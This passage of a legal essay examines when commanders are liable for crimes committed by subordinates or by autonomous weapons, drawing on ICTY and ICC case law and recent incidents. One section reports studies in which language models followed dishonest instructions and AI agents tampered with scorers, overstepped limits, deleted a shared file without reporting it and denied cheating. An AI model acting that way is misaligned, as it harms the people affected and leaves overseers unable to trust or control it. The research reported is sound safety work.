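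Heller's veto would also help with lawful orders that leave something out. It would have stopped the strike on the bus in the cutting if the weapon had classified the bus correctly. If the software had mistaken the house above the road for a military post, the veto would not have protected it. Heller acknowledges that machines will sometimes struggle to tell civilians from fighters, but people do too. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. A soldier's willingness to refuse an order doesn't protect someone the soldier has mistaken for an enemy.

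A soldier can also hold back when the law permits an attack. Shany and Shereshevsky (*Programmed to Obey*, 2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may come to follow the law better than people do. They object that these weapons would systematically use as much force as the law of war allows, though it permits force against legitimate targets without requiring it. Heller thinks this restraint is too rare to matter much, since nearly 90 percent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law entitles them to. Restraint can also endanger the soldiers who show it. Heller retells a story from Anzio in the Second World War, where British soldiers scared off an exposed German instead of shooting him, and their sergeant complained that the German would now give away their position.

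A commander who gives soldiers very broad permission can expect them not to use all of it, but a weapon that optimizes an objective will use any part of it that raises its score.

### Telling people and machines to cheat

Researchers cannot order soldiers to kill civilians to see who refuses. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied a much milder wrong, lying about die rolls. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true total was 35 and the highest possible total was 60, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

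In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program. Some of those who delegated wrote a rule for each possible roll, others picked example reports for the program to learn from, and a third group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were similar.

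| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | about 75% |
| By choosing examples | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by moral cost. Someone who turns a dial toward profit leaves the method to the machine and doesn't have to face the lie, as they would if they wrote "if the roll is 2, report 6." A commander who sets an objective is in much the same position as the person turning the dial. However, the dial also makes cheating easier to record, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as dishonest, even a single notch toward profit by someone with only a vague idea of what it would do.

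The third study tested how people and machines carry out instructions. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, and 975 others acted as the human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. The human and machine agents differed much more in whether they complied. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79 percent of the time. Many of the people reported honestly instead, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions.

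The closest thing to a replication is the team's fourth study, in which participants could evade a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the dice and tax experiments, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the fully dishonest instructions, while machines carried out about 95 percent in the dice experiment and about 60 percent in the tax experiment. Research on other tasks gives reason not to generalize about delegation. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation increased prosocial behavior in a game where players must contribute to avert a shared loss.

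Lying about dice is very different from fighting a war, because nobody dies, the sums are trivial, and no superior can punish a refusal. Authority alone can drastically change how people behave. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, an experimenter pressed participants to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks to another person, and 26 of 40 continued to the highest level. A soldier also has comrades to protect and years of practice in obeying. The 25 to 40 percent is therefore weak evidence of how many soldiers would carry out an unlawful order. The contrast with the machines is more informative, because the people had some reluctance to overcome, whereas the machines had very little by default.

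The researchers tried adding reminders about fairness, reminders that false reports are dishonest, and a statement that the machine was never permitted to misreport a roll. The flat prohibition worked best when it came at the end of the user's own instructions. The prohibition resembles Heller's veto, except that somebody had to foresee the particular wrong and forbid it explicitly.

Tests on military orders are scarcer. In *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight leading language models requests that openly violated the law of war. Most of the models refused, though some complied when requests used technical wording or asked for code. Openly criminal requests are the easiest to recognize. A model that refuses every criminal request could still choose the bus when given the lawful order to stop six lorries.

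### What AI agents did in 2026

The models in these experiments are now old. Newer models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and are relevant here because some weapon software, including Scout AI's Fury, uses a large AI model to make the plan.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Across 20 models and 25 scenarios, rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without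 reporting it.

The deleted file is similar to the bus, because the agent pursued its assigned purpose and destroyed something that any colleague would have known to leave alone. The range of scores also shows that "AI" is too broad a category for this question. Commanders using the best and worst models would be relying on very different subordinates, if they are subordinates at all. But the rates can't be compared with the Army's 10 percent, because that figure is the share of people who admitted to at least one incident, whereas Gray Swan counts runs of a task.

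Agents also break stated limits. The UK's AI Security Institute counts it as cheating when a model leaves the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Its tests asked models to find a hidden item on a computer system within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that four of the models cheated in between 9.1 and 14.1 percent of their 475 runs each, and that most models would not admit it when asked. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used may miss cases.

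A constraint in an optimizer's formula would have ruled out such plans. A prohibition given to a language model in words is only part of the text the model responds to, and its effect depends on how the model was trained.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured that effect on 22 models and 23 security tasks. When given no warning, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0 percent. A prompt that listed the prohibited behaviors and threatened automatic failure reduced this to 8.5 percent. Four models cheated more after such warnings, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. Corn's field commander, who could not influence the weapon, would now have some influence over it, but not enough to rely on.

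Newer models may be much better at staying within their task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Agents can also pick up misconduct from one another, as soldiers do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent still did so after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. An army punishes one soldier partly to deter the others, but many of these agents learned how to cheat even from a cheat that was rejected.

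### Whether this is judgment in the legal sense

The law relies on a soldier's judgment to prevent crimes and holds the soldier responsible when that judgment fails. Software can also prevent some crimes. A weapon that reliably does not fire at anything it classifies as civilian protects people whether or not it understands why, and it may do so better than a frightened young soldier.

A lieutenant who shells a village can be blamed because he chose to do it, and under some rules his free choice may break the link between the commander and the crime. Heller argues that an autonomous weapon makes no such choice. In his view, it carries out its programming even when nobody could have foreseen the result, so it remains an instrument of the people who developed and used it. Both sides of the debate over these weapons generally accept that a weapon cannot have the mental element of a war crime,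 though Heller notes that a few legal scholars disagree, including Buchan and Tsagourias.

Some of the 2026 agents are hard to fit into Heller's account, because they broke stated rules and, as The Next Web reports, most of them did not admit it when asked. If a soldier did this, observers would conclude that he knew he had done wrong. But a model's false denial doesn't prove that it understood the rule, since its training may have produced both the cheating and the denial. Even if the model did understand, its developer could only retrain it, which might prevent a repetition but would not hold anyone accountable for the harm.

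A commander can still use results like these, provided they come from the same version of the software under realistic conditions. They measure how often a product fails, as a dud rate does for shells. Knowing that a weapon exceeds one stated limit in twelve helps a commander judge the risk of using it, but does not shift the blame to anyone else.

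## Whether the commander is liable for giving the order

A commander who gives an order knowing that a subordinate or a weapon is likely to go too far may be guilty because of the order itself. This liability is direct and doesn't depend on whether the commander failed to supervise anyone afterward.

Once the prosecution proves that a commander explicitly ordered a crime, there is little room to dispute his liability. In October 2025 the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader in Darfur, of crimes that included ordering the execution of prisoners. According to the presiding judge, quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal, he made detainees lie down in a line and then told the fighters to shoot them.

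When a crime follows a mission-type order, the commander has usually ordered something lawful or vague rather than the crime itself. The commander's guilt then depends mostly on what he or she expected to happen, and international courts disagree about how strongly the commander must have expected the crime.

### Awareness of a substantial likelihood

Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia in April 1993, when some of them killed more than a hundred Muslim villagers at Ahmići. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him of ordering crimes there and elsewhere. The trial judges sentenced him to 45 years in prison, according to the ICTY's (2004) summary of the appeal.

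The trial judges held that anyone who gives an order knowing that there is a risk of crimes, and accepts the risk, is guilty of ordering them, so they did not think they had to find that Blaškić wanted a massacre. They applied this rule broadly. For example, they held that he deliberately risked violent crimes by sending military police into offensives when he knew there were criminals in their ranks. They also reasoned that he must have ordered the defense of the town where he had his headquarters, and so had risked his troops taking hostages to defend it.

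Blaškić objected that the trial judges' standard would make a commander answerable for anything that happened once an order was under way. The ICTY appeals judges rejected the standard for much the same reason. They held that knowledge of any risk, "however low", can't be enough, because violations are always possible in war and every commander who issued an order would be guilty.

The appeals judges looked to national law for a better standard. The US Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal codes, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Australia's High Court treats a person who causes a death as a murderer if they knew that death or grievous harm was probable, but not if they knew only that it was possible. German courts accept a lower probability, provided the result was not completely remote, but they also require that the person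 endorsed the result or came to terms with it.

Under the ICTY's test, a commander is liable for ordering a crime if they give an order with "awareness of the substantial likelihood that a crime will be committed" in carrying it out. Giving the order with that awareness counts as accepting the crime, so the prosecution need not prove separately that the commander approved of it. The judges did not say what percentage would be substantial. They reserved a lower threshold, awareness that the crime was possible, for people who had already joined a criminal enterprise.

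The new test helped Blaškić, as did a great deal of new evidence that emerged after the trial. The appeals judges read his written order for the Ahmići area as a lawful order to guard against an expected attack. They held that his knowledge of the troops' record showed at most that he knew crimes were possible. They cleared him of the massacre, upheld mainly convictions over the treatment of detainees, and reduced his sentence to nine years.

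### Virtual certainty at the International Criminal Court

Article 25 of the ICC's Statute makes people directly liable if they commit a crime alone, jointly with another or through another person, or if they order, solicit or induce one. Under Article 30, which sets the mental element, someone intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

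A commander who does not want a crime may still see that one could well happen. If the commander also accepts that risk, lawyers in continental Europe call this state of mind *dolus eventualis*. Whether Article 30 includes it was the main legal question about risk in the case of Thomas Lubanga, whose militia recruited children under fifteen in the Ituri region of Congo and used them to fight. He was tried as a joint perpetrator, not for giving an order, but Article 30 applies to both unless the Statute provides otherwise.

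The ICC changed its position during the case. Before the trial, its judges held that *dolus eventualis* was enough in two situations. If the risk was substantial, the judges would infer from the person's decision to go ahead that he or she accepted the result. If the risk was low, the person had to have clearly or expressly accepted the result. The trial judges rejected this in the *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012), because the Statute uses "will occur" rather than "may occur", and because the drafting history suggests that the states left out recklessness on purpose. But the majority then confused matters by writing that the accused must know of a "risk", and that a low risk was not enough.

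On appeal, the ICC (2014) held that the trial judges should have avoided the word "risk". It set the standard for foreseeing future events at "virtual certainty", because nobody can be absolutely certain about the future.

Lubanga had agreed with others to build an army strong enough to control Ituri, a plan that may have included aims that weren't criminal. He argued that the recruitment of children wasn't inevitable and that he had ordered it stopped. The judges still ruled against him, finding that he knew the conditions in Ituri, where the same group had already recruited and trained children, and that carrying out the plan there was virtually certain to bring in more children.

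Under the judgment, the lawful purpose of a mission-type order does not protect a commander who knows that subordinates will commit crimes to achieve it. But a commander who only takes the risk that they will, even recklessly, isn't guilty at this court of ordering those crimes.

| What the commander expects | Liable for ordering under the ICTY's test? | Liable for ordering at the ICC? |
|---|---|---|
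| A crime is possible, as in any war | No | No |
| A crime is substantially likely | Yes | No |
| A crime is virtually certain | Yes | Yes |
| The commander wants the crime | Yes | Yes |

Some crimes have their own mental element. For the recruitment of children, for instance, it is enough under the court's rules that the recruiter should have known the child's age. Some academics also disputed the court's reading of Article 30. Badar reports the German scholar Kai Ambos's view that the article could include versions of *dolus eventualis* that require more awareness of the result. Ambos was commenting on an earlier case, and the 2014 ruling leaves little room for his argument.

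The second row of the table matters most in practice, because commanders who give open-ended orders often see a real danger of harm without being sure that harm will follow. Their liability may depend on which court tries them. The ICTY closed in 2017, but national courts can still treat its test as a statement of customary international law. The United States has not joined the ICC and normally tries its own soldiers by court-martial.

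### Loosely worded orders to people

The ICC has dealt with one order that set a criminal result and left the method open. In 2012 it issued an arrest warrant for Sylvestre Mudacumura, the military commander of the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group in eastern Congo. Early in 2009 the group had issued a general order, on his authority, to create a "humanitarian catastrophe". Its soldiers then killed, raped and mutilated villagers and burned their houses.

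The ICC (2012) set out four elements of ordering: (1) the accused holds a position of authority; (2) the accused instructs another person, in any form, either to commit a crime or to do something in the course of which a crime is carried out; (3) the order has a direct effect on the crime; and (4) the accused is at least aware that the crime will follow in the ordinary course of events. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that Mudacumura had ordered war crimes, though nobody claimed that he had chosen each village or victim. He died in 2019 without standing trial, so the defense could never contest the finding.

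Older and more recent cases show how much depends on proving what the commander said and what the words covered.

Kurt Meyer commanded an SS regiment in Normandy in June 1944, when his men shot captured Canadians. A Canadian military court tried him at Aurich, Germany, in December 1945. The charge sheet, reproduced on the history website PHDN, alleged that he had "incited and counselled" his troops in Belgium and France before 7 June 1944. *The Abbaye Ardenne Case*, the UN War Crimes Commission's report on the trial, identifies the crime as inciting them to deny quarter, which means refusing to take prisoners. Prosecution witnesses said he had made remarks to the effect that his regiment took no prisoners. The prosecution also accused him of ordering prisoners shot at his headquarters or, alternatively, of being responsible for the shootings. Meyer denied the charges.

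The court convicted Meyer of counselling his men to deny quarter. Legion Magazine reports that it also found him guilty over 18 deaths and acquitted him over 23 others. The court acquitted him of ordering the shooting of seven prisoners at his headquarters, but convicted him on the alternative charge of being responsible for their deaths. It therefore treated his general remarks as a crime in themselves, but not as an order for every killing that followed. It sentenced him to death, a Canadian general commuted the sentence to life imprisonment, and Meyer left prison in 1954.

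On 9 May 2006, during Operation Iron Triangle, soldiers of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division raided a suspected insurgent site near Lake Tharthar in Iraq. They shot an unarmed elderly man and captured three other men. Some of the soldiers then cut the prisoners loose, shot them, and claimed they had tried to escape. Soldiers told investigators that their instructions for the raid were to kill all military-age males. Colonel Michael Steele, the brigade commander, denied giving such an order.

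*The New York Times* reported in January 2007 that an Army investigation had blamed Steele for leading soldiers to believe that they needn't distinguish fighters from civilians on this mission, though the investigation considered the confusion unintentional. The Army reprimanded Steele but did not charge him. Two soldiers pleaded guilty to murder and received 18 years each. A court-martial convicted their squad leader of negligent homicide, and an appeals court overturned that conviction in 2011. No one appears to have reopened the question of Steele's liability since.

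Even on the soldiers' account, the alleged order covers at most the first killing, because an instruction to shoot men on sight during an assault doesn't extend to prisoners whom the soldiers have already disarmed and tied up. A commander could therefore be liable for the first death but not for the next three. If Steele did not see how his soldiers would understand him, he also lacked the awareness that either international test requires. An army can reprimand a commander for careless wording, but it is hard to convict him of ordering murder on that basis.

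The facts of the US boat strike of 2 September 2025 are clearer than the orders behind it. Turse (2026) reports in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* that Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered an attack on a speedboat in the Caribbean carrying 11 men whom the administration considered drug traffickers. Two survived and drifted on a piece of the hull for about 45 minutes before a second missile killed them. Two more missiles sank the wreck. Turse (2025) reports in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* that Bradley asked his top lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, for advice before he ordered the second strike.

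A press report then said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone on the boat. This Was News' *News on December 02, 2025* (2025), which summarizes an Associated Press article, reports the responses. Hegseth said he had seen no survivors in the water and cited the "fog of war". The administration suggested that Bradley had decided on the second strike, and the White House called this lawful and within his authority. Lawmakers whom Bradley briefed that week said he had denied receiving an order to kill everyone. Under the Pentagon's own manual, attacking the survivors of a sunken ship is illegal.

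The alleged order to "kill everyone" is both disputed and ambiguous. Given before an attack, it might mean using enough force that nobody survives the explosion, or it might mean leaving nobody alive whatever their condition, which would be an order to deny quarter. Killing the two men on the hull would exceed the order in the first sense but carry it out in the second. If there was no such order, the one to examine is Bradley's, which was specific. His request for legal advice may show that he believed the strike was lawful, but that belief doesn't make the strike lawful.

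The administration and its critics also disagree about whether any of these orders could be lawful. A classified Justice Department opinion treats the drugs as military targets because they fund cartels with which the administration says the country is in an armed conflict. Turse reports that experts in the law of war and members of Congress from both parties reject this argument. If they are right, the first strike was illegal too, and there was no lawful order for anyone to exceed.

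By the start of September 2026, the campaign had included more than 65 attacks and killed more than 225 people. US Southern Command maintained that every target met the legal criteria. In an August report, the Pentagon counted no civilians among the dead (Turse, 2026, *Total Whitewash*). As of late 2026, no investigation appears to have published a finding about the second strike, and there is no public record of a trial.

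### Putting a weapon in the subordinate's place

Suppose a commander tells an optimizing weapon to stop six lorries on a valley road, and it destroys a bus. Under the elements in the Mudacumura decision, the instruction doesn't count as ordering, even if it looks exactly like a mission-type order, because ordering requires one person to instruct another and the weapon isn't a person. Legally, the commander has used an instrument, as an artillery officer does, and the question is whether the commander committed a crime with it.

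Article 25 also covers committing a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The classic example is a bomber who gives a parcel to a courier who doesn't know what is inside. The bomber commits murder, using the courier as an innocent tool. Drafts of the Statute long covered only the use of innocent tools, but the final text also covers someone who uses willing killers. The court's case law, which the Case Matrix Network collects, requires the perpetrator to have "control over the will" of those who carry out the crime.

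This rule does not cover a weapon that selects its own actions, even though the commander acts through it. The wording requires another person, and a weapon is not a person and has no will to control. The Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The rule also isn't needed here, because it deals with a second human being whose act stands between the perpetrator and the victim, and no such person stands between the commander and the victim.

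However, the weapon may well have a human operator. If the commander knows that the weapon will hit the bus and has an unsuspecting operator launch it, the operator is in the courier's position, and the commander commits the crime through the operator. If the operator also knows, the commander has ordered a crime in the usual way. US military law may be simpler to apply, because Article 77 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice also covers anyone who "causes an act to be done" that would be punishable if that person did it directly.

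The mental element also changes when the commander uses an instrument rather than ordering a subordinate. Under the Blaškić test, the commander foresees a crime that somebody else will commit. A weapon commits no crimes, so a court would instead have to ask whether the commander was aware that the weapon would strike people whom the law protects. How sure the commander had to be would depend on the rules for the crime itself.

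In practice, the courts still differ on whether recklessness is enough. When the ICTY tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, it held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The ICC would still apply Article 30 of the Rome Statute, its founding treaty. Heller likewise notes that recklessness sometimes suffices under customary law but that the Statute requires intent and knowledge for direct liability.

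### What the prosecution has to prove

The order's effect on the crime is easier to prove when the commander used a weapon that worked as designed. If a soldier committed the crime, the prosecution has to show that the order had a direct effect on it, and the defense can answer that the soldier acted out of revenge or panic. The weapon's strike can be explained by its objective, its limits and the situation, without considering a second person's choice.

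The wording of an order is also easier to establish when it is given to a weapon. Meyer, Steele and Hegseth all disputed the words attributed to them, whereas a weapon can store its objective and every later change to it. Heller finds it difficult to imagine someone deliberately using an autonomous weapon for a war crime without leaving a trace in the system. Such records are useful only if developers build them in and investigators can get access to them. They also show only what someone entered, and that person may not have understood what the weapon would do with it.

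Critics of these weapons worry that responsibility will be spread over too many people. The programmer, the manufacturer, the officials who reviewed and bought the weapon, the commander and the operator could each blame the others. Heller replies that having more people involved may help, because only one of them has to be guilty for someone to be held responsible, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them knew of a flaw in the weapon. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about this flaw, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

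It is doubtful that a programmer who knows about a defect and keeps quiet is liable for aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting means helping with someone else's crime, and the officer in the example hasn't committed one. The ICTY also required the helper to know that their acts assisted the principal's specific crime, and the ICC's Statute requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating a crime. The programmer may be badly at fault without meeting either standard.

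The knowledge needed to predict a strike can also be divided among several people, so that none of them could predict it alone. In the valley road example, the programmer may know that the objective contains no penalty for civilian deaths, and an intelligence officer may know that a bus uses the road at night, while the commander knows neither. Because a criminal court judges each defendant by what that defendant knew, all three might be acquitted.

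The commander's own awareness is no easier to prove than before. A commander who honestly believes that the weapon avoids civilian vehicles is not aware of the danger. One who knows that it has no such limit, and that civilians use the road at night, may be aware of a substantial likelihood, depending on the traffic. Virtual certainty would require more, such as having watched the weapon hit the bus in every simulation and knowing that the bus was due before dawn.

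Heller concedes that proof will be harder where a system is inherently unpredictable, because people may not be able to judge how likely a given action is. He adds that courts always have to infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably, especially if it has already violated the law of war, can hardly plead ignorance. That argument is good where recklessness is enough, but much weaker at the ICC, because a few earlier failures do not make the next one virtually certain.

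### Whether soldiers leave the same gap

If a weapon does something that nobody foresaw, nobody will be directly liable. Human Rights Watch and other critics consider this a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons. Heller accepts that such cases will occur but argues that they also occur with human soldiers. Wind can push bombs meant for a military base into a civilian area. Dozens of civilians may arrive at an ammunition depot while a missile is already in the air. A soldier may attack an ambulance believing that it is a tank, or shoot a child whose stuffed animal looks like a grenade. None of these attackers is guilty of a war crime if the mistake was honest, even if it was grossly negligent.

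In Heller's view, then, the objection succeeds only if weapons leave a larger gap than soldiers already do. There is some reason to expect this from adaptive weapons. The legal scholar Neha Jain, whom Heller quotes, argues that because these weapons operate in open environments that no set of rules fully covers, and can change how they pursue the goals people gave them, errors that the programmer can't fully predict or control are inevitable. Heller agrees that the critical question is how often such errors happen, but he thinks critics look only at the technology's limits and forget how often fear, fatigue and bias lead soldiers astray. Neither side has error counts that would settle the question.

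Heller's parity argument has another problem besides frequency. He compares a weapon's errors with a soldier's mistakes, but the weapon on the valley road did not mistake the bus for anything else. A soldier who knowingly hit the bus would be guilty of a war crime, so there would be no liability gap. When a weapon hits it, nobody is guilty unless someone expected that to happen or, under the looser standards, saw a serious enough risk of it. The parity argument holds for malfunctions and misidentification, but not when an optimizer selects a protected target it has correctly identified. If Heller's built-in veto worked reliably, it would eliminate many of these cases, and the rest would be more like his examples.

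How one measures the gap also matters. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes on civilians, 60 by honest mistake and 40 as deliberate crimes. Weapons doing the same work carry out only 50, but nobody foresaw 45 of them. The number of strikes for which no one is liable falls from 60 to 45, while their share rises from 60 to 90 percent. Civilians are clearly better off with the weapons. But Heller himself treats accountability mainly as a way to deter future crimes, and if commanders escape liability in nine cases out of ten, criminal law gives them little reason to examine the objective before the next launch.

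## When a subordinate's excess relieves the commander

International criminal law has no single codified defense for a commander whose subordinate went too far, and neither do the United States, England or Germany. Russia's criminal code has a short article on excess, but it covers only accomplices to a crime, not officers who gave lawful orders. Elsewhere, a commander who raises excess as a defense relies on general rules about causation, complicity and intent.

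Those rules rest on attribution and foresight. When a responsible person freely chooses to do something, the law tends to treat the act as that person's own, even if someone else created the opportunity. A commander who neither intended nor expected an act also usually lacks the mental element required to be liable for it.

If a lieutenant ordered to open a road by dawn shells a village, his commander can usually argue both that the lieutenant chose to do it and that he himself did not foresee it. Sometimes only one of these arguments is available. If the commander knew that the lieutenant had shelled two villages the week before, he can still point to the lieutenant's choice but can't claim surprise. If the commander instead sent a nine-year-old boy to throw a grenade into a bunker, and the boy threw it into a house, the commander might be surprised but couldn't blame the boy's free choice.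 A weapon doesn't choose freely either, so the commander can argue only that he did not foresee what it would do.

The English judge Michael Foster had already separated the two grounds in 1762. He asked what a person had in substance ordered or advised, and then what was likely to follow in the ordinary course of events. The UK Supreme Court quoted him at length in *R v Jogee* (2016).

### When the choice was the subordinate's own

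H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the standard account of attribution in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that when lawyers and ordinary people trace the causes of a harm, they stop at the free, deliberate and informed act of someone who exploits a situation that another person created. In their example, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to die out when B, acting independently, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. B, not A, caused the forest fire, but A would have caused it if a breeze had revived the flames instead.

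In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, followed similar reasoning in the case of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone in his hostel. The other man injected himself and died. The court quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the dead man was an adult who knew what he was doing and had made his own choice.

A soldier who obeys an order acts for a reason the commander gave him, and Hart and Honoré treated such cases separately from those in which one person merely gives another an opportunity. The soldier's decision to obey may be free, but it doesn't relieve the commander. Attributing the act to the subordinate relieves the commander only if the subordinate chose to do something the order did not require.

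Foster's test was whether the crime committed differed in substance from the one urged. If A urges B to commit one crime and B knowingly commits a different kind, B "will stand single in that offence", but A remains guilty if B changes only the time, place or manner.

Anyone who issues a mission-type order with a criminal purpose will find it harder to escape liability by arguing that a subordinate exceeded it, because the order leaves the manner open from the start. In the 1970s a member of the Ulster Volunteer Force, a paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, guided a car of attackers to a country inn. He knew that they planned violence but not whether they would shoot, bomb or burn the place. The UK Supreme Court explains that he was guilty because the attack fell within the range of crimes he had meant to assist.

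A lawful order authorizes only lawful methods. A lieutenant who deliberately shells a village under such an order has done something different in kind from what was ordered, so the case for attributing the act to the lieutenant rather than the commander is strongest here.

### What counts as expecting the act

Courts have disagreed more about foresight. The leading case for holding people liable for excesses they could foresee is the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999). Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, belonged to an armed group that drove non-Serbs out of their villages. Five men died in the village of Jaskići, and no evidence showed that Tadić had personally killed any of them. The trial judges acquitted him of the killings, which they thought might have been the "unauthorized and unforeseen act" of one member of the force. This reasoning amounts to an excess defense, although the judges did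 not call it one.

The appeals judges reversed the acquittal. They accepted that nobody is guilty of a crime he did not commit or otherwise take part in, but held that people who join a common criminal plan can also be guilty of crimes outside it. The crime must be a natural and foreseeable consequence of carrying out the plan, and the accused must have been reckless or indifferent to the risk. For example, if a group agrees to expel villagers at gunpoint and one member shoots a villager, all the members can be guilty of the death even if the plan never mentioned killing. Lawyers call this form of liability extended joint criminal enterprise. In a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the judges found that Tadić knew such killings were likely and "willingly took that risk".

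The foresight requirement is low. The IRMCT's *Natural and foreseeable consequences*, a digest of rulings from the body that took over the ICTY's remaining work, describes a "possibility" standard. The accused must have been able to foresee that the crime might happen and must have willingly taken that risk.

Some of the precedents behind the doctrine contained little legal reasoning. In December 1944 a German captain named Heyer sent three captured British airmen through Essen under escort. He told the escort, loudly enough for a crowd to hear, not to interfere if civilians molested the prisoners, and added that the prisoners ought to be shot. The crowd beat the airmen and threw them off a bridge, and all three died. A British military court convicted Heyer, the escort and three civilians, although the prosecution could not show that any of the civilians had struck a fatal blow. The ICTY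 judges had to infer the court's reasoning from the lawyers' arguments and the verdicts. They concluded that the court must have thought the killings foreseeable to those who merely struck a blow or incited the crowd.

In 2010, pre-trial judges at the UN-backed court for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia reviewed these precedents and found them too weak to show that extended liability was part of customary law in the 1970s. The ICC has not adopted the doctrine either, and the doctrine's test of possibility is hard to reconcile with the ICC's requirement of virtual certainty.

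The Tadić doctrine applies only to people who already share a criminal purpose. An officer who orders a company to stop six supply lorries has joined no criminal plan, so the doctrine does not make him liable for his subordinates' excess, however foreseeable. His liability depends on the stricter thresholds for ordering a crime.

In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held that a rule English courts had applied since the 1980s was a mistake. Under that rule, someone who joined in one crime was also guilty of a companion's further crime if he had foreseen that the companion might commit it. The case concerned Ameen Jogee, who had stood at the door of a house in Leicester shouting encouragement while his companion stabbed a man to death inside. The court held that a jury may treat foresight as evidence that someone intended to encourage a crime, but not as a substitute for that intention. Australia's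 High Court refused to follow the decision later that year.

The judges called it "hopeless" to argue that Jogee was guilty of nothing, since he had at least joined a violent confrontation that plainly risked some harm. A new jury convicted him of manslaughter. An excess can therefore reduce the crime someone is liable for without removing liability altogether.

The necessary intention can also be conditional. In an English case of 1831, two men went out to steal apples and one attacked a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury that the other man was guilty of the attack only if the two had set out intending to resist capture with extreme violence. An officer who intends his soldiers to clear a road, and to burn the village if the villagers resist, likewise intends the burning, even if he hopes it won't be necessary.

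### When the subordinate hits the wrong victim

Sometimes a subordinate tries to follow the order exactly but attacks the wrong person. Prussia's highest court decided the classic case in 1859. A timber merchant named Rosahl promised a laborer named Rose a reward for killing a carpenter. Rose lay in wait at dusk, mistook a seventeen-year-old schoolboy for the carpenter and shot him dead.

The mistake did not help Rose, who meant to kill the person in front of him and did so. The court held that it did not help Rosahl either. According to a model answer from the University of Bonn, the prevailing explanation is that the hirer's guilt depends on the killer's, so a mistake that doesn't affect the killer's guilt doesn't affect the hirer's either, unless the events lay outside ordinary experience.

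Karl Binding, a German criminal law theorist, objected that the court's reasoning would make the hirer answer for too much. If Rose had noticed his mistake, waited for the next passer-by, shot the wrong man again, and continued until he killed the carpenter, Rosahl would be guilty of all the killings, though he had wanted only one. Heinrich (2025), in a teaching sheet for German law students, gives a simpler version in which one mistaken killing precedes the intended one. The criticism is that the court's approach makes the hirer liable merely for setting events in motion and doesn't look closely at the particular crime.

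One reply is that Rosahl ordered a single killing, so any later killing is an excess for which Rose alone answers. This limits Rosahl's liability to one death, but it has the odd result that he would be guilty of killing the schoolboy, whom he never wanted dead, and not of killing the carpenter he wanted killed.

The problem came up again in a recent arson case. A man in eastern Germany suspected an acquaintance of informing on him to the police, and he hired others to burn the garage on the acquaintance's family farmstead. He pointed out the property briefly from a moving car at night and then sent the wrong address. Using a map service, the arsonists ended up at another family's home 500 meters away and set fire to the garage there. The next day the man saw that the farmstead hadn't burned and told them to try again, and they went back to the wrong house. He learned of the mix-up only after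 this second fire. He slapped their leader, drove him to the farmstead and told him to burn exactly "this house". The third fire caused €1.6 million in damage.

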